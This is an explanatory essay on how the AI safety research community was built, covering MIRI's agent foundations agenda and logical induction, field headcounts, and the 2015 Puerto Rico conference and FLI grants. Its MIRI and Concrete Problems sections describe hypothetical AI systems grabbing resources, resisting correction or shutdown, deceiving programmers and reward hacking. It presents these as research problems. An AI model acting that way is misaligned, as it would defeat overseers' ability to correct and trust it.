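# How the AI safety field has built its research community: training, policy and basic research

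## The field, its size and the case for building it early

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, especially very capable ones. It includes mathematics, experiments on language models and the drafting of laws. AI alignment is the part that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. AI governance is the study and practice of the laws, standards and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI.

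AI safety is young as a paid occupation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a private American organisation, was founded in 2000, and for years very few other organisations worked in the field. Much of the early money and many of the early recruits came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Companies, universities and governments joined later, mostly after 2020.

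Field-building means enlarging or improving a field rather than doing its research. The EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* uses the term for any effort at "growing, shaping or otherwise improving" AI safety as an intellectual community. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026), a guide from a career-advice non-profit, lists the usual forms: fellowships, careers advice, conferences, student groups, shared offices, public communication and grantmaking. Its case for the work is that an hour spent training people or finding them jobs may lead to many hours of research by others.

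### Where the borders lie

Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety, and the disagreement affects who gets funding and whom politicians consult. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the simplest answer, which they call the Safety Conception. Under this definition, a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. It covers studies of biased algorithms, misinformation and privacy breaches just as much as studies of AI-assisted terrorism or of systems that escape human control.

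Most AI safety researchers would probably accept that definition, but the two philosophers argue that many do not apply it. They identify two narrower ideas used in practice. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with disasters from future systems. The stated reason for the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss their work, is the risk that powerful misaligned AI poses to civilisation. Under the Engineering Conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, the discipline of identifying hazards in aircraft or power plants, estimating their likelihood and recommending ways to reduce them. Taken strictly, this second idea would exclude much of the field's founding work, including the philosophical arguments that capable systems might seek power, and proposals to license large models.

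Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the broad definition because it explains why a philosopher writing about power-seeking and a programmer writing software to flag unusual inputs belong to the same field. They also think it should reduce harm, because policymakers would then hear from experts on present harm and experts on future harm together. The definition still excludes research on whether a government may legitimately use AI, or on justice for people whom an AI system has already harmed, unless that research also aims to prevent harm.

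The argument for hearing both groups is persuasive. But counting people by the broad definition would include the large community working on bias and privacy, which would hide how few people work on catastrophic risks. Most of the organisations that built the field had those risks in mind.

### Researchers, engineers and policy specialists

The work requires at least three kinds of people, including researchers, who identify possible harms, study how current models behave and develop ways to control them. Some researchers work on interpretability, which examines a model's internal computations to explain its outputs. Others work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor. In one proposed method, called debate, one AI system gives an answer, a second attacks it, and a human judges which system has won.

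Engineers turn such ideas into working tests and monitoring software, run experiments on large models and protect those models from theft. Benjamin Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk* (2026), writes that the bottleneck in alignment research is fast becoming engineering and operations (the staff who keep an organisation running). Policy specialists draft laws and standards, negotiate between governments and plan for emergencies. Todd considers the shortage of people in government who understand the technology especially pressing.

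Most AI safety training is for research. According to 80,000 Hours, the field-building organisations Kairos and Constellation estimate that fellowships will train around 2,000 AI safety researchers in 2026, but only about 300 people for other roles.

### How many people work in the field

The newest estimates of the whole field's size are rough. Zershaaneh Qureshi's 80,000 Hours article *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (2026) puts the number of people focused on the most important risks from advanced AI at "a few thousand". Todd also says there are thousands, compared with more than 100,000 people working to speed AI up.

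Parmy Olson (2026) reported in *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together employed 373 people full time on safety, a little over 3% of their more than 11,000 staff. The companies had declined to give her numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It counted generously, including participants in bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) and fellows on temporary contracts. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low but again gave none of their own. Anthropic said that the figure of 119 attributed to it "materially understates" the true number because safety work runs through all its main teams.

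The most detailed source on the field's individual organisations is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, from September 2025. McAleese listed every organisation he could find, noted when it began, and estimated its staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person working full time. He based these estimates, which he calls intuitive guesses, on team pages, LinkedIn and published research. He counted 604 FTEs in 67 active technical organisations and 500 in 49 policy, governance and advocacy organisations, or about 1,100 in total. His first version had 620 FTEs in 68 technical organisations and 489 in 45 policy, governance and advocacy organisations, but he revised it after a reader noticed that one group, Apart Research, appeared twice.

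In 2022 McAleese estimated 300 technical and 100 other FTEs. The total nearly tripled in three years, although part of the rise comes from a more thorough search. The new data also raised the figures for earlier years, for example from fewer than 50 technical researchers to more than 100 for 2016. Estimates from around 2022 were uncertain. *How many people are working directly on reducing existential risk from AI*, published by 80,000 Hours in January 2023, also put the total at about 400 people, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000.

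McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the technical FTE figures and found growth of 21% a year, which implies a doubling time of ln 2 / ln 1.21 ≈ 3.6 years. If that pace held, there would be about 1,200 technical FTEs in the first half of 2029.

The rate is somewhat doubtful because McAleese gave each organisation its present size for every year since its foundation. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 safety researchers in his data from 2010 onwards. This inflates the early totals and understates growth. A reader who knew the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing such research, against roughly 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. Comparing his technical figures for 2022 and 2025 (300 and 604) gives growth of about 26% a year, but the wider search inflates that result. Another reader estimated that the number of researchers making AI more capable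 grows by 30% to 40% a year. If that is right, safety researchers are becoming a smaller share of all AI researchers even though their number is growing.

A more basic criticism is that McAleese counted only people at organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety, which Qureshi thinks probably makes his total too low. The count leaves out university researchers who work on safety full time but belong to no such organisation, and most of the recent growth in safety papers has come from outside the dedicated organisations. Even listed academic groups can be undercounted. The Center for Human-Compatible AI has 10 FTEs in the data, but one of its researchers put the technical staff at about 18. Anthropic has 40, a third of what Glass.ai found, partly because McAleese included only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability. The technical list includes only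 one research group in China, at Peking University, with 10 FTEs.

Some entries are too high. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a British institute with a broad programme in ethics and the humanities, is listed with 25 FTEs, though someone who works there guessed that perhaps a quarter of its work concerns the governance of transformative AI (AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did). Overall, the count is still more likely too low than too high. One reader extrapolated from McAleese's revisions to his older figures and suggested that the true number of technical staff might be 50% to 100% higher than his current count, or 900 to 1,200 people. Much of the remaining gap between that estimate and "a few thousand" probably depends on how one defines the field.

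The field is small by any of these counts. Qureshi notes that The Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees. McAleese was somewhat reassured by other comparisons, such as the roughly 3,000 researchers behind the Human Genome Project, and concluded that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. But the genome comparison makes AI safety look more tractable than it is, because the genome researchers knew what a finished genome would look like, and no one has a comparable test for a safe AI system.

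### The case for building the field early

One reason to train people before the danger has fully arrived is that expertise grows slowly. Qureshi argues that someone who could be very useful in ten years has to start learning now, and deep technical problems may themselves take years of research. More money cannot speed up this process much. The field already lacks experienced researchers to supervise newcomers and grantmakers to judge their proposals, and both jobs usually take years of practice.

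Institutions change even more slowly. Qureshi gives the example of the Paris climate agreement, which came about 50 years after the first scientific warnings about global warming. The think tank Forethought applies the same reasoning to AI in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Laws written after an intelligence explosion has begun, when AI systems are rapidly improving AI itself, could come too late. Forethought therefore wants governments to act now against extreme concentrations of power, for instance by ensuring that data centres and the supply chain for advanced chips are spread across democratic countries.

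Researchers also don't know which problem will come first. It might be a loss of control over an AI system, an engineered pandemic or a seizure of power by a small group. A community with varied skills can work on whichever arises, while a single research project can prepare for only one.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of this argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 29*, a page-by-page summary of the relevant chapter, he reasons that many problems can wait because people in the future may be better equipped to solve them, so effort today should go to problems with a deadline. Among these, he favours projects that look good in many scenarios and on many moral views, and in which extra work yields a lot of extra progress.

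Two activities pass his tests. The first is strategic analysis, especially the search for "crucial considerations", which are ideas that could reverse a judgement about whether a policy helps or harms. The second is capacity-building, which means assembling a capable group of people who take the future seriously and can respond to new information. His main example is an informed network of donors. Strategic analysis depends on this capacity, since discovering that the field has been pursuing the wrong policy is of little use unless someone can change course.

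The main objection to building the field early is that early work may aim at the wrong systems. Researchers who began before anyone knew how advanced AI would work had to guess, and staffing figures suggest the field has since moved away from some of those guesses. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to reason, decide and pursue goals, began at MIRI well before today's language models. It accounts for about 8 of the 604 active technical FTEs in McAleese's data. This small share doesn't prove that the mathematics was mistaken, because researchers also follow money and fashion.

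Waiting for real systems to study does not remove the difficulty either. Nguyen and Barnett (2026), in *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment*, observe that many people in the field work on making current or next-generation models behave well. They say these researchers hope that those models will help align later ones and that the approach will still work for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Nguyen and Barnett stop short of calling this a mistake. But if the later systems differ enough, work on today's models will also fail to apply to them.

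The objection is stronger against particular research programmes than against field-building in general. A researcher who has learned to design a careful experiment can apply that skill to a new kind of model, and an official who knows how a ministry works can still use that knowledge when the technology changes. But people who have built a reputation on one approach may be slow to leave it, and a funder can keep an outdated programme going for years. Early field-building is therefore more likely to be worthwhile when it teaches general skills and leaves people free to change direction.

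Recruitment can also do harm. 80,000 Hours concedes that field-builders may steer people into less useful work than they would otherwise have done, or put off the most able people by making a poor first impression. Some critics think the field has made matters worse so far, by advertising the economic potential of AI or by tying AI safety to liberal politics in voters' minds. 80,000 Hours believes that bad outcomes are much rarer than good ones, but it is a field-builder itself and admits that people who turn away are hard to survey.

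### Ten attempts

Ten cases cover the main ways in which people have tried to build this community. MIRI set out to do basic research with private money. A conference in Puerto Rico helped to draw in university researchers, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, became the field's main funder. BlueDot and ARENA run courses for newcomers, MATS places them with research mentors, and Horizon and similar fellowships send experts into government. Public money supports the UK AI Security Institute, a state body with its own researchers, and the Alignment Project, a fund for basic research. The International AI Safety Report brings scientists' advice to governments. In the last case, the 2026 Hugging Face breach, outside researchers had to help, so it tests the community's readiness. The cases include all three kinds of worker and both private and public funding, and they range from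 a newcomer's first course to an emergency, so readers can compare what each approach cost and achieved.

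## MIRI: a private institute for basic research

MIRI started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its purpose was to speed up AI, almost the opposite of its present aim. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, it kept that purpose until 2005, when its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, grew worried about what a superintelligent system might do.

It took time for mathematics to become MIRI's main work. In 2026 Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and now works on agent foundations, published *What just happened?*, a history of the field. Several people who had known the early institute commented on it. One had become a research associate hoping to work on the mathematics of decisions, but found less of it going on than expected. Wei Dai, whose ideas on decision theory appear in MIRI's later research agenda, recalled that around 2013 the institute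 still planned to build a self-improving "Friendly AI" itself, with a small team. As Ngo understands the plan, its first step was to solve the theoretical problems.

By the end of 2014 MIRI had written these problems down as a research agenda. The announcement, *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), listed six supporting papers, one for each problem area. In 2016 MIRI named the agenda "agent foundations" to distinguish it from a second one.

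### Why theory should come first

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) begins by arguing that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a system far more capable than people would tend to take resources that people need and to resist attempts to change it. Its designers would have to specify good goals and build a system that reliably pursues them. Because they would make mistakes, the system would also have to let them correct it.

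Testing alone could not show that the designers had succeeded. Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell in which an evolutionary algorithm had to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced this solution. A system smarter than its designers would presumably find stranger solutions, and might do so when it was too late to stop it. The designers therefore need to understand why the system should keep working outside the test.

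For that understanding, designers need an exact statement of the problem the system is meant to solve and an explanation of why this particular system solves it. The explanation must wait until the system exists, but theorists can work on the problem statement now, which is the core of the argument for starting early.

The agenda's main historical analogy comes from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. He accepted that Charles Babbage's calculating machine could do algebra, where each step follows necessarily from the last. In chess no move follows necessarily from the position, so Poe concluded that no mere mechanism could play it. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which is to draw the tree of all possible moves and replies and work backwards from the final positions. No computer can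 search the whole tree, but the solution defines a good move, and programmers can judge their shortcuts against it. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to describe a similar ideal for general intelligence.

The analogy shows that intelligent observers can go badly wrong because they lack a concept, and that an ideal method can be useful even if nobody can run it. It is weaker evidence that theorists can find the right concept decades in advance, because Shannon wrote when electronic computers already existed, and chess has fixed rules and a clear ending. Soares and Fallenstein concede that application has often come before theory, but they argue that theory should come first where mistakes could kill people.

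They also had to explain why researchers could not leave the work to future AI systems, so they chose problems that would be unsafe to delegate. A capable system could help improve computer vision even if its own vision were poor, since better vision would serve most of its goals. But if a system had reasons to deceive its programmers, nobody could trust it to work out how to remove those reasons.

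One of the resulting problems concerns the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Suppose the players are two copies of one program. Under standard causal reasoning, each copy should betray the other, because its choice cannot affect the other's. But identical programs must make the same choice, so under a good theory they should cooperate. Another problem is to design a system that shuts down when someone presses a button, but has no reason to press the button itself or to prevent others from pressing it.

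Soares and Fallenstein anticipated the complaint that much of this work sounds like general AI theory, which could help people build powerful systems of any kind. They replied that developers might well reach superintelligence with flawed theories and rough methods, but that such a system would be unlikely to share human interests. They accepted that early work might prove irrelevant, but judged that making no preparations was the larger risk.

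### Logical induction, a worked example

MIRI's best-known result concerns uncertainty about mathematics, which ordinary probability theory cannot describe. An example is the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then every true statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. So if the claim is true, a perfectly consistent reasoner would have to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation.

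People and computers do not know everything that follows logically from what they know. A programmer may know every line of a program and still not know what it will print. Soares and Fallenstein considered this limit important for safety because it affects an AI system whenever the system predicts what a plan or a piece of software will do.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. On day n the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ) between $0 and $1 for each sentence φ. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means the reasoner gives φ a probability of 75%. A slow process, such as a community of mathematicians, proves theorems, and Dₙ is the set of sentences proved by day n. Traders look at the prices so far and buy or sell shares at the current ones.

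To judge a trader, one works out the value of everything the trader has bought and sold in every world that is still plausible. A world here is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence, and it is plausible on day n if simple logic finds no conflict between it and Dₙ. Write Tᵢ for the trades of day i, including the cash paid or received, and PC(Dₙ) for the set of plausible worlds. The trader exploits the market if the set

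{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W ∈ PC(Dₙ) }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader can gain without limit while risking only a fixed sum. A market is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. "Efficiently computable" means that the time needed to work out the strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, the proof arrives on day 10, and a trader buys one share a day. By day 9 the trader has paid $4.50 for nine shares and could lose all of it, because the shares are worth nothing in the worst plausible world. On day 10 the trader holds ten shares that cost $5 and are worth $10 in every plausible world, a gain of $5. The gain then grows by 50 cents a day without limit, reaching $50 by day 100. The reasoner can stop this only by raising the price towards $1.

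Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. For example, mathematicians may be able to prove that at least one of two sentences is true, but never prove either one alone. Ten shares in the first at 20 cents each and ten in the second at 30 cents each cost $5 in total. Once the joint proof arrives, they are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. To meet the criterion, the reasoner must therefore respect logical connections between sentences as well as individual proofs.

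It isn't obvious that any reasoner can meet this criterion. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Traders should buy at 40 cents, when the sentence is true, and sell at 50 cents, when it is false. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling could exploit any price. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by requiring that trades change continuously with prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do nothing at some price in between. Each day, their algorithm combines more traders into one "supertrader" and sets prices from which the supertrader cannot profit. They prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any such process of deduction.

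Many good properties follow from this one criterion, usually because a reasoner without them would lose money to a trader. If a price swung forever between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain 20 cents each time, so every price must settle. A logical inductor also learns patterns before it can check them. Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this, and the program takes longer to run on larger inputs. The claim "on input n, this program prints 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write but slow to verify. For large n, the inductor gives the nth claim a probability near 100% by day n, perhaps long before the program finishes running. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the inductor learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that a distant digit is a 7.

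Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem leaves a great deal out. Their algorithm is far too slow to use. Most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, so a user cannot tell in practice when to trust a price. It does not help a reasoner decide which questions to spend time on. The algorithm also satisfies only 12 of the 17 properties that they collected from earlier writers. For example, it cannot become certain of a general law after seeing all its instances, which no computable method can do while also being fully consistent in the limit. A logical inductor has beliefs but no goals, so the theorem cannot show that any system is aligned.

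MIRI hoped that logical induction would help indirectly with AI safety. In the announcement, MIRI's *New paper* (2016), Nate Soares gave the example of an AI system that learns what people want by watching them. If a person makes a losing chess move, the system should not infer that the person wanted to lose. To avoid this mistake, it needs a model of someone who has not worked out all the consequences of a move, and logical induction offers an idealised model of this kind.

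The same month, a mathematics blog post, *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), discussed the paper as an answer to the old question of when a probability for an unproved conjecture is reasonable. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) then gave a shorter account. The original paper succeeded as basic research because it made a vague question precise and answered it, but it was still a long way from a method for building a safe machine.

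### How MIRI found people

MIRI recruited mainly through writing. Yudkowsky's essays on AI risk and his long fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, reached people who would not have read a technical report. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many of today's most prominent researchers say these works led them to join the field. Ngo thinks the novel brought in more people who could reason well about alignment than later efforts to win over famous people did.

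Readers could then argue with established researchers on LessWrong, a forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's blogging. The AI Alignment Forum later offered a more selective version. MIRI also had an Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, where early work towards logical induction appeared. Workshops and a summer fellows programme let promising mathematicians and programmers try the research in person.

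This route suited people who taught themselves and liked to argue in public. It was less good at reaching established scientists, many of whom were suspicious of the field. Transformer describes forums that offer fast and often generous feedback but are also closed. Researchers must earn the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, even if they work on alignment for a living. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places. A common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

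From 2018 MIRI also left some of its research unpublished. A good theory of reasoning could help anyone who builds reasoning machines, whether or not those machines are safe. One of Ngo's commenters asked him what discovery in agent foundations would help alignment without also helping AI companies make more capable systems. But MIRI recruits through its writing, and unpublished research cannot attract students or be checked by outsiders.

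### From mathematics to politics

MIRI's own assessment at the end of 2024 was that progress had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster" and that catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend the most advanced AI research (MIRI, 2024). Longterm Wiki quotes an admission from the same year that the institute's main research initiative had "largely failed". MIRI had moved on from logical induction to other projects by then, so the phrase is not a judgement on that work.

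MIRI changed its strategy in January 2024. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that its leaders had lost hope of solving alignment in time and were somewhat more hopeful about an international agreement to halt development for a very long time. MIRI made policy change and public communication its top priority, and Malo Bourgon, until then the chief operating officer, became head of the institute. One reader of MIRI's strategy update welcomed the change but wondered whether staff hired for their technical skill and their optimism about alignment could do such different work.

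MIRI responded partly by starting new teams. When Roko, an EA Forum user, asked what the institute was doing, a member of its communications staff said it had a new Technical Governance Team, a communications team and some work in Washington, and was doing much less alignment research than before. MIRI's charitable status limits its work in Washington. In 2025 it published *The Problem*, a free summary of its case, a month before the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

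The governance team's most detailed proposal is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops AI from becoming more capable until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

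The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would have covered it. Countries would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory onward. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored building. Because better algorithms can get more out of the same chips, the treaty would also restrict some research. People could keep using existing AI systems.

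Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed treaty, the world would lose some benefits of AI and the United States would give up its lead. They also acknowledge that inspections might leak secrets, that governments might abuse their new powers, and that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

Much of the disagreement about this strategy is about how likely disaster is. In *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, a critic objects that MIRI's leaders put the risk above 90%, while experienced researchers who know the same arguments, such as Rohin Shah and Paul Christiano, put it much lower. Scher and colleagues try to avoid this dispute by arguing that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. That makes the treaty easier to defend than MIRI's forecast, but a reader who accepts 10% may still prefer a less drastic remedy.

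Outsiders had asked for more attention to politics long before. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, complained that researchers treated the danger as a technical problem. He argued that even if alignment were solved, most people could end up badly off if superintelligent systems were left to serve firms competing for growth. MIRI's treaty would postpone that outcome without settling who should control AI afterwards.

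### Did the bet fail?

The simplest reading is that MIRI chose the wrong mathematics. Developers built today's language models by training large neural networks on huge amounts of data, and did not need a theory of ideal reasoning. An early contributor to agent foundations wrote in reply to Ngo that the subject has little to do with aligning the systems now being developed, and called it an "extremely fun field of math/philosophy". MIRI tried to move closer to machine learning with its second agenda in 2016. It dropped that agenda when two researchers left, according to the *Agent foundations* page on Issawiki, a personal wiki.

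Ngo defends the original choice. He argues that motion and life also looked too complicated for a short theory before Newton and Darwin, so the messiness of intelligence today is little evidence against one. He grants that some fields have stayed messy. Another commenter objected that engineers built steam engines long before physicists had a science of heat. A third replied that James Watt's improved engine had relied on Joseph Black's research into heat. Both were partly right. The example suggests that theory does best when it has working machines to learn from, and MIRI's theorists had none that resembled the systems they feared.

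Ngo's explanation is that the effort was too small. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017, the year it gave OpenAI $30 million. Daniel Dewey thought MIRI was about the right size, and pointed out that few AI researchers supported its mathematics. Ngo considers this a poor test, because most AI researchers did not yet take the danger seriously.

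It is hard to know what MIRI would have done with more money. Wei Dai fears that it would have paid for MIRI's own attempt to build a superintelligence. Ngo doubts that MIRI still had that plan in 2016, and adds that solving the theory first would at least have been a safe way to fail. By the time MIRI changed course, the number of able researchers was probably a tighter limit than money. Only a handful of people work full time on agent foundations, while at the end of 2024 MIRI had just over two years of reserves, more than it usually had when it asked donors for help.

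The evidence is better for a third reading, that MIRI trained people and raised questions that others took up. Christiano wrote early papers on logic and probability in MIRI's circle, then worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center and became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. One of Ngo's commenters traces current research on deceptive AI systems to earlier theoretical work. Basic theory has also received public money, through the Alignment Project. But on this reading, MIRI's influence came more from its writing than from its theorems. Yudkowsky's essays and fiction, which he could have written without a mathematics institute, drew in the researchers whom Transformer describes.

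MIRI also influenced people who built the systems it feared. Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, to the investor Peter Thiel at an event Thiel co-hosted with the institute. Thiel's firm became an early investor in DeepMind, and Thiel later told the writer Sebastian Mallaby that Yudkowsky's endorsement had mattered a great deal to him.

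## The Puerto Rico conference and the recruitment of university researchers

MIRI's essays and forums reached few established scientists. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics were suspicious, as people are of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston think tank that volunteers had started in 2014, tried a more conventional approach. It invited leading AI researchers to a conference in January 2015, asked them to sign an open letter and then offered them grants.

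### The conference and the open letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held the meeting in San Juan from 2 to 5 January and did not announce it until it was over. According to its *2015 Annual Report* (2016), 79 people took part, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for the event. FLI spent $2.9 million in 2015, but only about 5% of that (roughly $145,000) went to conferences, mostly the Puerto Rico meeting.

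The organising committee gave the event scientific standing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists all three founders of DeepMind on the committee, along with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Peter Norvig of Google, who together wrote the standard AI textbook. A professor who would have ignored an invitation from MIRI could more easily accept one from this committee.

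The participants spent about three hours on each of four subjects: AI and the economy, the route to human-level AI, a possible intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky and Shane Legg of DeepMind were on its panel. After lunch people talked in small groups on the beach. FLI admitted no journalists, and nobody could repeat a remark without the speaker's permission.

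The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its open letter on 11 January. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, reported more than 70 signatures that day. FLI's page for the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), now shows 11,251. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three leading figures in deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks).

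The letter's signers agreed only that research on making AI "robust and beneficial" was important, timely and possible to begin at once. The letter contains no reference to extinction or superintelligence, which helps to explain how LeCun and Yudkowsky could both sign it. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of what most signers thought about catastrophic risk.

The accompanying list of research topics was more specific. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, began with near-term matters such as unemployment, liability for accidents with self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. They then divided the technical work into four parts:

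- Verification: proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
- Validity: making sure that a system which meets its requirements does not also do unwanted things.
- Security: preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control: keeping people able to correct the system once it is running.

The difference between the first two is important. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". The system can still do harm if φ is false or if ψ was the wrong requirement. Russell and Norvig's example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can obey perfectly by repeatedly dumping the same dirt on the floor and cleaning it up. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. No proof can detect this mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against.

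For the long term, Russell and colleagues applied the same thinking to systems that surpass people at most mental tasks, including systems that rewrite themselves, which MIRI was already studying. They compared a modest research budget to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely. The comparison is fair about the size of the risk, but it makes the research sound too reliable. An insurer has to pay after a fire, while research on systems that nobody has built may turn out to be useless.

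### What Musk's money paid for

Four days after the letter appeared, Musk promised FLI $10 million. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that the agreement among leading AI researchers persuaded him. FLI's call for proposals excluded work aimed only at making AI more capable. According to *Communications of the ACM*, it favoured research that would still help if AI became far more capable than it was at the time.

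About 300 researchers and groups applied for $105 million in all. With the help of 16 reviewers, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose 37 projects. The annual report gives the total awarded as $7.1 million, but the individual awards it lists add up to about $6.7 million. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million. FLI planned to spend Musk's remaining $4 million later, on whichever areas looked most promising.

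Thirty-two of the grants went to research projects and ranged from $20,000 to $342,727, averaging about $150,000. Russell received the largest, for work on aligning AI with human values. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University received $200,000 to study how an AI system can recognise situations its designers did not foresee and act cautiously in them. Other projects dealt with weapons, financial markets and the economics of automation. MIRI received $250,000 for its mathematical work. Bostrom received $1.5 million for a policy research centre at Oxford and Cambridge, and four smaller grants paid for conferences and teaching.

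Several projects tried to get AI systems to learn what people want by observing their behavior. Owain Evans at Oxford received $227,212 to work on one problem with this approach. The usual algorithms assume that people choose the best means to their ends, so they infer the wrong preferences when someone procrastinates or acts on impulse. Paul Christiano received $50,000 to design systems that do what a human overseer would have told them to do, without consulting the overseer every time.

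Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to Musk's money. *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that this was the first call for proposals explicitly aimed at mainstream academic work on AI safety, and that Open Philanthropy worried that rejecting good applicants would put them off the subject. It liked the proposals but criticised the process. FLI told finalists that requests under $100,000 had a better chance, and such small sums hardly justified a long application. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly why deep learning, which became the basis of today's most capable systems, was under-represented. Only one of the 32 project titles refers to deep networks.

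Eighteen months into the projects, Open Philanthropy reviewed the results. FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Daniel Dewey, who had helped to run the round before he joined Open Philanthropy, thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow and nine others were promising, though he had little confidence in these judgements. Eight grants had gone to people or groups within effective altruism who would probably have done similar work anyway. Dewey and his colleagues had also become more concerned that academics might describe their existing research as safety research without changing it. Small budgets may have encouraged this, since many projects received about $60,000 a year, less than one graduate student cost.

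The indirect effects may have been larger. An official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter, and Russell persuaded the foundation to include similar language in one of its calls for proposals.

### The concern restated as machine-learning problems

Six researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. The first author, Dario Amodei, had reviewed proposals for the FLI grants. Two others, Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had attended the Puerto Rico conference and received grants. The paper covers accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that can emerge when developers specify the wrong objective, train a system carelessly or make other mistakes in building it.

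"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described five problems, which a household cleaning robot can illustrate. The robot may break a vase because nobody told it to protect vases (negative side effects). It may dump dirt just to collect it again (reward hacking). Its owner cannot check every room it cleans (scalable oversight). While learning, it might try a wet mop on an electrical socket (safe exploration). A robot that learned its job in a house may behave badly in a factory (distributional shift).

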